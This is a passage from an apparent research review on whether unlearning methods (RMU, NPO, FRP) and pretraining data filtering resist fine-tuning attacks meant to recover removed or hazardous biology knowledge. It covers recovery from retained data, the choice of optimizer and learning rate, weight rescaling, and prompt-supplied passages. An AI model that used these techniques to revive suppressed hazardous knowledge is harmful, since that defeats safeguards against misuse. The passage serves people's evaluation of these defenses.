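| Reference | 0.064 | −0.001 | +0.017 | +0.007 |
| RMU | 0.105 | +0.307 | +0.315 | +0.637 |
| NPO | 0.126 | +0.089 | +0.071 | +0.205 |
| FRP | 0.055 | +0.024 | +0.015 | +0.049 |

With both kinds of data, the RMU model regained 0.637 and the reference model gained 0.007. One pass therefore teaches almost nothing to a model that starts without the facts, so nearly all of the RMU model's recovery must have come from its own weights.

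Retained pairs alone revived 0.307 in the RMU model, so an attacker needs no forgotten examples to achieve this much recovery. The attacker does need the 3,600 to 3,960 retained pairs, but these contain nothing a developer would consider hazardous.

A few forgotten examples can also be enough for recovery. The smallest forget set contains 40 pairs about two authors. One pass over them raised extraction strength from 0.150 to 0.485 for the RMU model, but only from 0.069 to 0.096 for the reference.

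The models in these experiments learned the TOFU facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. The good results for the pruning method FRP therefore need confirmation on other kinds of facts. The poor result for RMU is more convincing because this kind of test seems to favor the defense.

### The same examples with different learners

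Recovery from retained pairs alone varies a lot between models. The 3-billion-parameter RMU model regained only 0.068 from retained pairs, but 0.700 from retained and forgotten pairs together. Chen and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter RMU model, which started at 0.035. It reached only 0.039 after training on retained pairs and 0.038 after training on forgotten pairs. Training on both brought it to 0.461, while the reference reached 0.068.

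This model still held the facts, but this attack recovered them only when it combined the two kinds of data. An auditor who had tried each kind separately would have concluded that the model had forgotten them. Paraphrases of the forgotten pairs also failed, leaving the model at 0.037.

The choice of optimizer and learning rate made just as much difference. These are the results after one pass over the same 4,000 pairs:

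| Optimizer and learning rate | RMU model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Plain gradient descent on small batches, 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| AdamW, 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.068 |
| AdamW, 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.103 |
| AdamW, 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.109 |
| Adagrad, 0.0001 | 0.597 | 0.083 |

The table shows that 4,000 examples are enough to attack this model, though somebody who tried only plain gradient descent at that rate might report that they are not. At the highest AdamW rate, recovery was low because the training had damaged both models.

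Repeating the examples also helps recovery. After five passes with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the RMU model reached 0.936 and the reference 0.126. The reference kept learning from the data in later passes, so the comparison becomes less informative as the attack gets longer. The clearest test uses enough training to revive hidden facts but too little to teach new ones.

### Filtering before training

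The TOFU reference model is a small-scale example of data filtering, since it was never trained on the facts that the other models had to unlearn. O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested the same idea on general-purpose models with 6.9 billion parameters.

Their filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two of 6,178 key terms. In the second, a small language model reads the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. The "strong filter" version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the key terms flagged 98% of the documents on hazardous biology, but more than half of all flagged documents were harmless. Even with the second stage, the filter added less than 1% to training compute.

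Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. On the 868 WMDP-bio questions that are hard to guess from the answer choices, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one 34.7%. When the models judged each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times by training it on biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models with circuit breaking, a method that trains an add-on to scramble the model's internal calculations on hazardous text. They report that filtering improved on existing defenses by more than a factor of ten.

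The papers used in this attack may contain answers to the test questions, so the attack does not separate recovering knowledge from teaching it. This makes the filtered models' resistance more impressive, because they were slow to use relevant knowledge even when the attacker supplied it.

Two other experiments come closer to the held-out design. In one, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles with the same settings as the attack. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so an attacker can defeat it without any hazardous examples. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise.

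Another experiment tested whether the filtered model was merely unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format, by training models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Scores on the harder WMDP-bio questions rose by only about two points for both the filtered and unfiltered models, and the gap between them remained. The filtered model therefore seems to have lacked some of the knowledge.

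O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that better attacks would probably recover more. The attack used about 0.2% of the 15,600 processor-hours needed to train one of the models from scratch. The models handle only text, were not trained as assistants and are weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-bio. Larger models might infer more of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

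The evidence covers what models know, not how they behave. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another team's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that the filtering did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works less well on behavior because a model can pick up tendencies from almost any text, whereas precise facts appear in few documents.

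### What rescaling the filtered model shows

Rosati and colleagues challenged these results by rescaling the filtered model to speed up its training. They also rescaled the unfiltered model to make it learn more slowly. Each of the 293 updates used four WMDP-bio questions, and 100 other questions stayed out of the attack for testing. These are the averages over three runs:

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to first reach 60% in training |
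|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The last column gives the median run. O'Brien and colleagues reported tamper resistance, but Rosati and colleagues call it an artifact of how the weights happened to be scaled and suggest that filtering may add little.

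The sped-up model caught up only on the training questions, where memorization is enough, and stayed six points behind on the held-out ones. If the runs are independent, a rough 95% interval for that gap is −7 to +19 points. The data are therefore consistent with no gap and also with the gap of almost 15 points between the two models as published.

The comparison was also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues did not try to speed up the unfiltered model. An attacker would use the fastest version of each, so the fair comparison is between

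$$\inf_g \tau^{\epsilon}(g\theta_{\text{filtered}}; A) \quad \text{and} \quad \inf_g \tau^{\epsilon}(g\theta_{\text{unfiltered}}; A)$$

where $g$ covers the rescalings available to the attacker. If some rescaling of the unfiltered model brings it to 60% in 50 updates, its advantage returns. The experiment also used a single learning rate, though the best rate may differ from one version to another.

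The slowed model shows that this attack is an unreliable measure of knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the unfiltered model scored about 53% on the full set of WMDP-bio questions before any attack. The slowed version gives the same outputs, so it must have started at about the same level, but after the attack it scored 42.7% on the held-out questions. It did slightly worse than the filtered model as published, even though its original training had included the hazardous papers. The attack probably disrupted the model's knowledge and did not run long enough to restore it.

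Another problem is that Rosati and colleagues drew on all 1,273 WMDP-bio questions, including those a model can answer from clues in the choices. Three capable models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them only the answer choices. The sped-up filtered model's 54.0% is therefore no higher than a model could score without reading the questions. It may have learned more about how the test's writers phrase right answers than about biology.

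O'Brien and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect. They trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting their WMDP-bio scores to fall, but the scores often rose. False text can't teach the right answers, so they suspect that it made the models better at using clues in the test.

A random split can also reveal answers, since a question in one part may rely on the same fact as a question in the other. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates from WMDP for this reason, but Rosati and colleagues did not report doing so.

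The challenge does undermine the use of step counts as evidence of missing knowledge. But the attack used 1,172 short questions, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on roughly 160,000 passages from papers. The shorter experiment therefore doesn't show how the rescaled model would fare in the longer one.

The task that Rosati and colleagues solve in one step consists of a single rule, which any one example reveals. If an attacker instead wants to teach a model a thousand independent facts, and the weights contain none of them, rescaling can make the model memorize each supplied fact sooner, but it can't reduce the number of facts the attacker has to supply. Hazardous biology lies between these cases because some of it follows from general principles and some consists of details that nobody could guess.

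A better experiment would try many rescalings and learning rates on each model and choose the fastest combination without using the test questions. It would test both models on independent facts that the attack data omit, remove the guessable questions, and use more than 100 test questions and more than three runs. If the filtered model then matched the unfiltered one, Rosati and colleagues would have good evidence that filtering adds little.

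### What an example is worth

The number of examples doesn't measure how much information they contain. A four-choice answer carries at most 2 bits about a fact, while a 2,048-token passage may explain a whole method. The format of a question can also affect how much the model recovers from it. Deeb and Roger recovered the most when they trained the model to predict the question, the letter and the answer together, instead of the letter alone.

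The price of an example also varies, so a safeguard that forces an attacker to find 1,000 unpublished laboratory results is much stronger than one that requires 100,000 public abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They guess that good fine-tuning data might require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, and that truly dangerous material might require more. They also say that nobody understands how the effort spent on such data affects an attack's success.

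Training data is easier to get if the attacker already has another capable model. O'Brien and colleagues had a commercial model write 1,000 test questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and an attacker could produce training questions in a similar way. If the other model can supply the missing facts, the attacker may not need the papers.

Some attackers do not have to train the facts into the model, because a filtered model can use a passage supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant passage with each question. Such an attacker needs the right document for each question, and the number of training examples does not measure that requirement.
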